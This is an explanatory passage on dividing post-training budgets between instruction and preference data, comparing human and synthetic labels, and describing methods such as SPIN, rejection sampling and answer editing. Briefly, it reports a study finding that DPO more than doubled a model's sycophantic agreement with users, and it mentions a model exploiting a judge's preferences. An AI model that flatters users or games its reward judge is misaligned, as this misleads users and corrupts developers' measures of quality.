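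Having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers may reduce this bias. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement with their own misconceptions, but haven't tested this. Lambert credits John Schulman with raising a similar question. He points out that separating the roles makes long conversations impractical, since each new message depends on which answer was chosen last.

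## How should a fixed budget be divided between the two?

The best evidence suggests buying some instruction data first, then spending most of the remaining budget on preference data. Skipping SFT altogether is the worst mistake, and avoiding it matters more than the exact split.

### Five ways to split a budget

Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each run had a budget of 100 to 20,000 records. They used 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it for SFT and the rest for DPO. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and an SFT share of 25 percent, a model trained on 2,500 answers and then 7,500 preference pairs. Counting records this way assumes that an answer and a pair cost the same.

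| Task | Answers for SFT | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Reddit users' own summaries | People's choices between summaries | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset | Highest- and lowest-rated answers to a prompt | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference answer |
| Following precise instructions | Synthetic answers from the Tülu 3 project | Synthetic pairs from the same project | IFEval |
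| School mathematics | Correct solutions by GPT-4o | A Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K, a set of word problems |

SFT alone gave the best results for budgets below about 1,000 records. With larger budgets, the best split usually included both kinds of data, and the share of preference data often grew with the budget.

Some of SFT's early advantage may come from the training settings. With batches of 16 and two epochs, DPO made only 125 updates on 1,000 pairs, at a tenth of SFT's learning rate, so it may not have changed the model much.

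Their most striking result is that 5,000 records with a 25 percent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75 percent share on every task except instruction following. The smaller set contains 1,250 answers and 3,750 preference pairs, and the larger one contains 15,000 answers and 5,000 pairs. The additional 13,750 answers and 1,250 pairs brought no clear improvement on tasks other than instruction following.

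The reasons may differ by task. In mathematics, GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so a set of 15,000 solutions presumably included several solutions to the same problem. In summarization, the additional answers came from Reddit users, who often summarize badly. A set of 15,000 varied answers by skilled writers might have been more useful.

### Why DPO fails on a base model

Runs that spent nothing on SFT and applied DPO directly to a base model did poorly. Smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics.

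Raghavendra and colleagues then fixed the budget at 10,000 records and gave SFT 10 percent, 1 percent or none of it. They report that giving SFT less than 10 percent of the budget improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 percent. Instruction following improved more gradually.

One example of the difference is a problem in which a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The last column gives the average length of 50 answers to test problems. For comparison, the training solutions average 457 characters.

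| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | States a price of $200, with no working | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 answers | Sets out clear steps, subtracts the $5 instead of adding it, and gets $94 | 426 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | Starts a calculation, then repeats one line until it stops | 568 |
| SFT on 1,000 answers, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | Sets out clear steps and gets $104 | 446 |

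Their explanation is that the base model seldom answers in steps, and DPO penalizes the policy for moving away from its reference model, here the base model. The formula for the best policy shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the base model gives well-organized solutions a total probability of one in a million, and they score 1 point more than any other answer. With β at 0.1, optimization multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises their probability to only 2 percent. If SFT first raises that probability to 1 percent, the same multiplication raises it to more than 99 percent. In the experiment, lowering β did slightly improve DPO's results in mathematics.

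Another possible explanation is the source of the mathematics pairs. The researchers sampled both answers from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had already undergone SFT on 1,000 mathematics solutions. Both answers in a pair would therefore usually be written in steps, so comparing them would teach a model little about choosing steps over a bare number.

The run with a 10 percent SFT share trained the same base model on as many solutions as the checkpoint that generated the pairs, so it started DPO from a similar checkpoint. SFT therefore both changed the reference model's style and made the pairs nearly on-policy, and the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed to the improvement. The run with no SFT also depended on 1,000 solutions outside its budget, because the researchers needed them to produce the pairs.

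The failure without SFT applies to offline preference training. Raghavendra and colleagues saw it with both DPO and KTO. R1-Zero, however, learned from answers it generated during training and did well without SFT.

### When answers and pairs have different prices

Making the synthetic mathematics data with GPT-4o cost $0.0023 per solution and $0.0011 per preference pair, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Using their existing results for mathematics and instruction following, the researchers also recalculated what the data for each run would have cost at cost ratios of 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 5.

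Under most of these prices, it worked better to buy some instruction data and then spend more on preference data. Spending a large share on instruction data was better only for small budgets, or when a written answer cost much less than a preference judgement.

An SFT share of 25 percent means one answer for every three pairs, but its share of the money depends on the prices:

| Price of an answer : price of a pair | Money spent on answers |
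|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 77% |
| 5 : 1 | 63% |
| 2 : 1 | 40% |
| 1 : 1 | 25% |
| 1 : 5 | 6% |

A team that applies "spend a quarter on SFT" to dollars will buy a very different dataset from the one in the experiment. If a written answer costs five times as much as a preference pair, spending a quarter of the money on answers buys only one answer for every 15 pairs.

The range of ratios that Raghavendra and colleagues examined is more useful than their human price for a written answer, which comes from the short crowd tasks in *Dynabench*. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives a minimum of one minute for writing an example for one such task, while a WebGPT demonstration took 15 minutes. But the timings from WebGPT and the book project imply ratios of 1.5 and 3.6 to 1, which are well within the range.

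The study is also limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and to offline preference training, so its results don't include any benefit from collecting new judgements as the model improves. The SFT answers for mathematics and instruction following were synthetic, and those for summarization were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The study is therefore better evidence about instruction data in general than about answers by paid writers.

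### How exact the split has to be

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) extended the study to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to online training with GRPO. They looked for splits that came close to the best one, rather than for the single best split. With a tolerance of 5 percent, for example, a split counts as near-optimal if it achieves at least 95 percent of the best score.

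For most tasks, the SFT share could vary by 55 to 75 percentage points within a tolerance of 10 percent, so a team could choose anything from, say, 25 to 80 percent. The researchers based this on budgets of at least 5,000 records, because the ranking of the splits often changed from one budget to the next below that size. This instability is also a reason to treat the earlier threshold of 1,000 records as approximate.

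When more data raises scores only slowly, a split can score within 5 percent of the best one and still waste most of the budget. If each doubling of the data adds 2 points, a split that scores 76 instead of 80 wastes three quarters of the budget, because the best split could reach 76 with a quarter of the data. The 5 percent tolerance is therefore consistent with the finding that a good split can match a worse one that uses four times as much data.

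A split can also fall within the tolerance and still lose most of the improvement from training. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on the helpfulness test before training and about 2.3 after it. A split that scored 2.07 would be within 10 percent of the best, but would have lost more than three quarters of that improvement.

Splitting the records equally is a natural guess, but it isn't always safe. Wang and colleagues measured how often an SFT share of 50 percent was near-optimal for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a share chosen by testing the smallest model in the same family:

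| Models and task | Tolerance | Equal split succeeds | Share chosen on small model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| Llama, instructions | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Llama, instructions | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Their procedure is to train the smallest model on five splits of the full budget, find the near-optimal range and use its midpoint for the larger model. They estimate the computing cost at about $2 for a budget of 10,000 records.

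For a team buying human data, however, the data costs more than the computing. Testing an SFT share of 100 percent requires 10,000 written answers, and testing a share of zero requires 10,000 preference pairs, so the team would have to buy twice as many records as its budget allows before it knew how to divide that budget. The method works well for choosing among data a team already has. A team that is still buying could run the test on public or synthetic data for a similar task, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the best range for one dataset is also the best for another.

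They also tested different prices, dividing dollars instead of records. As written answers became more expensive relative to preference pairs, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened. When a pair cost twice as much as an answer, only one tested split was near-optimal for the smallest Llama model in mathematics.

### Human pairs and synthetic pairs at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues compared the prices of human and synthetic preference data. They put human pairs at $1.30 each, and synthetic pairs at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. To make the synthetic pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the prompts and two answers to each, and a larger model voted 32 times on which answer was better. AI judgements have become much cheaper since 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put a single one at 6 cents.

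The same money therefore buys very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first by SFT on the chosen answers and then by DPO on the full pairs. A judge model compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers.

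With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and more data could make the model worse. Olmo 3 7B won 87.6 percent of its helpfulness comparisons at its best synthetic budget but 79.4 percent at $1,000, where it also broke off mid-sentence more often.

With up to $1,000 of data from HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, models performed about as well as their untrained versions. At $13,000 they became competitive, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat the best results they had achieved with synthetic data, though Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama won 59 percent of its comparisons with $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with its best synthetic set.

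Combining the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent $13,000 on mixtures, 95 to 99 percent of it on human data, and in nearly every case the average result was worse than with the better source alone. They trained on each mixture as a single dataset, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training on synthetic pairs first and human pairs later.

### How far that comparison can be trusted

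The price of a human preference judgement is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues estimated it by dividing the $60,000 or more that Anthropic spent on crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) by the number of conversations. Those crowdworkers were trying to make a model say harmful things, which is different work from comparing two helpful answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each judgement taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.

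Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human pair. At $0.10 per pair, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic set. At $2.00 per pair, based on WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison and a wage of $12 an hour, they would have cost $20,000. Synthetic data would still have been ahead at $400 in either case, but human data would have needed 2.5 times that amount to catch up on helpfulness at the lower price and 50 times at the higher.

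The training settings also put small datasets at a disadvantage. Every run used two epochs and batches of 16, so each stage got about ten updates from 76 human pairs and more than 12,000 from 98,000 synthetic pairs. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 epochs, and a team with only a few hundred expensive records would probably also train on them for more than two.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of human judgement, because the two datasets contained different answers. The human summary pairs date from 2020 and include summaries by the much weaker models of that time. A model trained by SFT on the chosen summaries learns to imitate them, however carefully people chose them. The synthetic answers came from a 2024 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in the test. A fair comparison of the judges would have required human labels for the same synthetic pairs.

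Among the human datasets, results depended heavily on the source of the data. Models trained on SHP, where preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, did worse than the same models without that training. Models trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew.

Finally, a model judged the outcome. It agreed with two of the researchers on 72 and 76 percent of the helpfulness comparisons, close to the 80 percent on which the researchers agreed with each other. But a model also chose the preferred answers in the synthetic training data. If the two models favor the same kinds of answer, training on one model's choices will raise the scores the other gives. For summaries, the judge also had strict instructions to penalize long or badly formatted output. Models trained on human data wrote summaries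 averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data, so this rule may have widened the gap in scores.

The result is still useful to a team with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary task. At those prices, the team could buy too few human pairs to make much difference, so synthetic pairs are a sensible start. The result is much weaker evidence against paying people to judge answers at a larger scale, especially answers from a current model.

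### A worked example

Suppose a team has a base model, a supply of prompts and $20,000 for human data. If annotators work at WebGPT's pace and earn $12 an hour, a comparison costs $2 and a written answer costs $3, or 1.5 times as much. If the task is harder and an answer takes 50 minutes to write, the answer costs $10, five times as much as a comparison.

| Plan | Answers at $3 | Answers at $10 |
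|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6,667 answers | 2,000 answers |
| Three pairs per answer | 2,222 answers, 6,667 pairs | 1,250 answers, 3,750 pairs |
| Nine pairs per answer | 952 answers, 8,571 pairs | 714 answers, 6,429 pairs |

If a written answer costs $3, three preference pairs per answer is a good starting point. Writing then costs $6,667 and comparisons cost $13,333, which buys more answers and more pairs than the 5,000-record purchase that worked so well for Raghavendra and colleagues.

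At $10 per answer, the same plan buys exactly those 5,000 records, but $12,500 goes to writing. Using nine pairs per answer would save about $5,360 on writing and pay for 2,679 more comparisons. SFT data would then make up 10 percent of the records, a share that was enough to repair most of the damage in mathematics. The book-summary project also supports this choice once the model has learned the basics, because an hour of comparing came to be worth more there than an hour of writing.

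The team can order 714 human-written answers for $7,140, train on them and read a few hundred of the model's own answers before dividing the rest of the budget. If most have the right form and a fair share are correct, it can spend the remaining $12,860 on comparisons. If the model still answers in the wrong form or almost never gets anything right, the team should first buy another 536 answers, which leaves $7,500 for 3,750 comparisons. Starting with the smaller order is safer because the team can add answers later but can't get a refund for ones it didn't need. It should wait to book the comparison work until it has seen the SFT model's answers.

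A budget of only $2,000 would make the choice simpler. Even at $3 per answer, it would buy at most 667 answers or 1,000 pairs, and SFT alone did best in that range.

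## Can either kind be converted into the other, or produced by a model?

Developers can convert either kind of data into the other, and a model can write the answers or judge them in place of people. Each conversion changes what a model can learn from the data. Using a preferred response as an answer to imitate discards the comparison with the rejected one. Developers can also build a preference pair by adding a second response to a written answer, but then nobody has judged which of the two is better.

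### Keeping only the better answers

The simplest way to turn preference data into instruction data is to discard the rejected answers and use the chosen ones for SFT. This needs no further human work, but a chosen answer can be better than the alternative and still be bad. In the earlier example, an annotator reasonably preferred the vague answer about the sky to one that gave the sea as the cause. Used as preference data, that pair steers the model away from the sea explanation, but SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model to copy its vagueness, including the "and stuff" at the end.

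The conversion can fail even when the chosen answers are excellent. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes a reasoning model that had already been through SFT and got worse after further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model. The researchers then followed the delta-learning idea, pairing Qwen3 32B's answers with answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and training with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 57.6 to 62.7 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and from 67.8 to 75.1 percent on a programming test, though it lost two points on some other tests. The model could still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers when it had little left to learn from imitating the better ones.

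A more elaborate conversion, called rejection sampling, preserves more of the annotators' judgement. Developers train a reward model on the preferences, sample several new answers to each prompt from the current model, and use the highest-scoring one for SFT. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round. On average, the reward model scores the best of 10 samples higher than about 91 percent of the sampled model's answers, and the best of 30 higher than about 97 percent. If developers draw new samples at every training step, the method becomes on-policy SFT.

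Rejection sampling still discards up to 29 answers per prompt, along with the margin by which the chosen answer won. If all 30 answers are wrong, the most convincing wrong one becomes a training example. The reward model's mistakes also enter the instruction data. Meta rated the quality of its SFT examples both with the reward model and by prompting a Llama 3 checkpoint, and the two ratings often disagreed. Meta saw no gains from rejection sampling for tool use, such as calling a search engine, and didn't use it there.

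### Pairing a written answer with a model's answer

The reverse conversion starts with instruction data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, SPIN. It repeats three steps:

1. Take the current checkpoint and sample its answer to each prompt in the instruction data.
2. Label the written answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.
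3. Train on these pairs with essentially the DPO loss, using the current checkpoint as the reference model, and start again with the result.

Nobody compares the two answers, so the label records only who wrote them. To see what the loss learns from this, let D(y) be the share of writers who would give answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the current checkpoint gives it. Suppose a pair contains answers y and z, one from each source. The probability that y is the written one is

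D(y)π₀(z) / (D(y)π₀(z) + D(z)π₀(y)) = σ( log(D(y)/π₀(y)) − log(D(z)/π₀(z)) )

This has the Bradley-Terry form, with log(D(y)/π₀(y)) as the score. The loss therefore rewards an answer for looking human-written rather than model-written. Any feature that helps identify the author affects the score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

Suppose that writers explain the sky correctly more often than the model does, and that the model also likes to begin with "Certainly!". If the two habits are independent, each contributes separately to the score:

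| | Model | Writers | Score advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct explanation | 70% | 95% | 2.10 |
| Doesn't begin with "Certainly!" | 50% | 99% | 4.60 |

The loss gives more than twice as much credit for leaving out a harmless word as for getting the physics right. An annotator comparing the two answers would probably ignore the word, but the loss does not account for whether a word matters.

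The result also depends on how far training goes. With β at 1, the best policy matches the writers exactly, as it would under SFT. With β at 0.5, it overshoots and explains the sky correctly 99.4 percent of the time. In the next round, the writers' answers would contain mistakes more often than the model's, so the loss would reward mistakes. Real training changes the model less than this, but the example shows why SPIN can't reliably take a model beyond its writers. Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the data, and they acknowledge that this limits performance.

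Below that ceiling, SPIN can help when SFT no longer does. The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B already trained on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and the pairs came from 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Two more epochs of ordinary SFT on the full dataset had raised it by less than a point. The first round of SPIN alone did about as well as DPO on roughly 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

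One example in the paper suggests that the model learned more than style. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The answer in the dataset said it had no current figures and named buses as the traditional favourite. After one round of training, the model also said it lacked recent statistics and gave no percentages.

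UltraChat's creators generated the dataset's answers with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues call the answers human. The experiment therefore shows a small model becoming more like a stronger one. Pairs built from ordinary annotators' writing could work less well. Bai's crowdworkers slightly preferred the model's answers to those of professional writers, so SPIN would often have labelled the less popular answer as chosen.

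With SPIN, a team that has instruction data can create preference pairs without scheduling judges. The human-written answers stay the same, and the model can generate new rejected answers for each checkpoint within hours.

### Editing the model's answer

A person can also correct a model's answer instead of writing one or choosing between two. Suppose the model writes, "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red because blue light has a longer wavelength." An editor changes "longer" to "shorter". The corrected answer is an example to imitate, and it also forms a preference pair with the draft. A choice between two independently written answers wouldn't show that this one word was the problem.

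The edit is also close to on-policy if the draft came from the model being trained, since the model already assigns most of the words a high probability. The identical opening words cancel in the DPO loss, so training acts only on the changed word and what follows it. But Razin and colleagues found that training on near-identical answers can make the chosen answer less likely. Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to its DPO loss, partly to prevent this.

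When Meta collected preference data for Llama 3 in 2024, annotators who had chosen between two answers could then edit the chosen one or tell the model how to revise it. Some records ranked three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. For tool use, annotators judged each message in a conversation separately and edited one if both options had major problems. The conversation then continued from the edited message. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to correct.

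The largest public set of edits comes from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries commented on and edited answers from various open models. Three to five people each wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences on every answer. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most and gave them to a different person, who edited the answer.

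| HelpSteer3 data | Answers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 81,642 | Written comments on each answer |
| Edits | 14,461 | The original answer, comments and an edited answer |
| Edit preferences | 3,274 | A good edit, with a bad edit or the unchanged answer |

The researchers left out answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and answers that most found unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. Editing therefore saves effort mainly on answers of middling quality. NVIDIA's version still took a fair amount of work, because several people had to write comments before anyone edited. Some early editors ignored the comments and changed what they personally disliked. Those edits tended to make answers shorter, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it.

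Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model to comment on answers and another to edit them. After SFT alone, the editing model returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear faults. This is probably because the SFT loss counts every token. If an editor changes 20 tokens in a 400-token answer, a model that copies the original still gets 95 percent of the tokens right. The researchers used the edit preferences to train a reward model that scored good edits above bad edits and unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the copying.

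They tested the system on Arena Hard, an automatic test with difficult prompts. One column below shows the score with comments and an edit added to each answer. The last column shows each model's score after SFT on a new instruction dataset generated by a larger version of the system.

| Model | Alone | With comments and an edit | After SFT on the system's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
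| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

Only part of the 26-point gain for Llama 3.3 came from editing. The system's first drafts came from the Nemotron model, which already scored 85.0, so Llama 3.3 was also learning to imitate a stronger model. Nemotron's gain of 3.4 points better indicates how much the comments, edits and selection of the best result added. In that last step, 14,461 human edits led to more than 20,000 model-written answers, with no further work by annotators.

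### Replacing the writer

Instruction data takes almost no human time to produce when a model writes the answers. But the answers are still off-policy if they come from another model, known as a teacher.

A teacher model also has to be better than its student. Meta's smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when they trained on programming answers from a larger model. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had no better teacher, and training on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta solved this by running the code and training the model on the programs that passed, which gave it information that its own writing lacked. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, then used any error messages to revise the solution. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

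For tasks that can't be tested in this way, the model's mistakes stay in the data unless a person or another model detects them. A model can also produce examples that are impractical for people to write. Meta relied mostly on synthetic examples for very long documents because annotators found reading such documents too tedious and slow.

### Replacing the judge

Using a model to judge answers removes the wait that makes preference collection hard to schedule. If a judge model takes five seconds per comparison and a hundred copies run at once, they can label about 250,000 pairs, the size of the largest weekly batch for Llama 2, in three and a half hours. A team can then sample and judge new pairs for every checkpoint without leaving paid annotators idle when a checkpoint is late.

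Some preference pairs don't need a judge. For a mathematics problem, a developer can label a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert gives another example, a prompt asking for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer asks a model for one poem with that rule and another without it, then labels the first as chosen. Both go into the dataset with the original prompt, so the pair teaches the model to follow the rule.

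But automatic labels also reflect the tendencies of the models used to make them. In a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The gap was similar in pairs where Qwen3 32B's answer was always chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, because larger models write longer answers. For conversational prompts, the researchers removed any pair whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

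Length is easy to see, but a tendency to agree with the user is harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the large-over-small pairs alone, so the AI judge can't be the only source of the bias. The large-over-small pairs have the same weakness as SPIN's, because the label indicates which model wrote the answer and the loss rewards anything that distinguishes one model from the other.

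A judge model's standards also come from its training data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists open judges trained on a leading model's verdicts or on human votes. Another was trained on its own verdicts, but only those that matched the intended answer in artificial pairs. Judges trained on verdicts from the same source may share its biases, which would make a panel of them less independent than it looks.

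### Where open recipes get their data

Two open recipes show how far developers have gone in replacing annotators. The first, Olmo 3, has a reasoning version and a conversational one. The SFT set for the reasoning version contained about 2.27 million examples. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, wrote most of the new answers in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. The researchers kept programming answers only if they passed tests written by GPT-4.1. The preference data consisted of 200,000 prompts, each with a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

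The conversational version used about 260,000 preference pairs. Roughly half came from the same two Qwen models without their reasoning. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of open models. The first version of this judging process didn't work. The researchers had replaced the judge and the models from an older project with better ones, but the resulting data was no better than the old data:

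| Preference data used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Data from Olmo 2, the previous version | 55.5 |
| New GPT judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

The researchers think the newer models' answers were all so strong that even an accurate judge found little difference between them. Including weaker models and rejecting the worst answer restored the contrast between answers. Combining the two kinds of pairs worked best, but about two thirds of the combination's advantage over the Qwen pairs came from a single reasoning test, so the benefit may not be as general as the average suggests.

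Neither kind of pair depended on answers from the checkpoint being trained. Olmo 3's developers could have generated and judged new pairs for each checkpoint, but they used automatic labels mainly to make a large fixed dataset cheaply. The results are further evidence that off-policy pairs can improve a model.

The second recipe is newer and uses even less new data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, without commissioning any human annotation or generating new SFT answers. The SFT set had 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers from models such as DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

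After SFT, Rufus-Air went through seven stages of reinforcement learning. The early ones used rewards that are hard to cheat, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works. A preference stage, in which a judge scored open-ended answers, came last. Chang and colleagues put it there to give the model less time to learn to exploit the judge's preferences. This stage raised the creative writing score on Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6 to 53.0. GLM-4.5-Air, as post-trained by its own developer, scored 60.3, although Rufus-Air beat it on every other reported test.

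These recipes show that a team can build a capable assistant without hiring people to write answers or choose between them. They don't show that human data has become unnecessary, because other companies trained the models that supplied the answers and judgements, and may have bought large amounts of human data to do so. Lambert points out that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Open recipes are therefore poor evidence of how much human data the leading companies still use.

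### What people are still paid for

Developers still buy prompts from people. When Llama 3 was weak at a particular mathematical skill, Meta asked people for problems that required that skill and had the model write the solutions. Most of Llama 3's SFT data was model-written answers, many of them to prompts from annotators. Developers also get prompts free from users. More than 300,000 of the prompts in Olmo 3's conversational SFT set came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

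Developers also pay for specialist knowledge. More than half of the HelpSteer3 feedback and edits came from annotators with skills in science, programming or languages other than English, and the science and programming tasks required relevant qualifications. Meta hired linguists and native speakers for Llama 3, but their work made up only 2.4 percent of its multilingual SFT data. The rest came from existing datasets, translations and the model's best answers.

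The third use is to check whether automatic scores agree with human judgment. NVIDIA's editing system did very well on Arena Hard, so the researchers asked staff annotators to compare its answers with the original model's on 50 ordinary prompts. Of the 44 usable comparisons, the editing system's answer was better in 16 and worse in 7, with no clear difference in 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9 percent of the time, so the human check only weakly supports the automatic result.

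When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI limited the length difference between the answers in each of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics. They kept the limit because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried both versions themselves. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, the version trained with the limit also had better benchmark scores.
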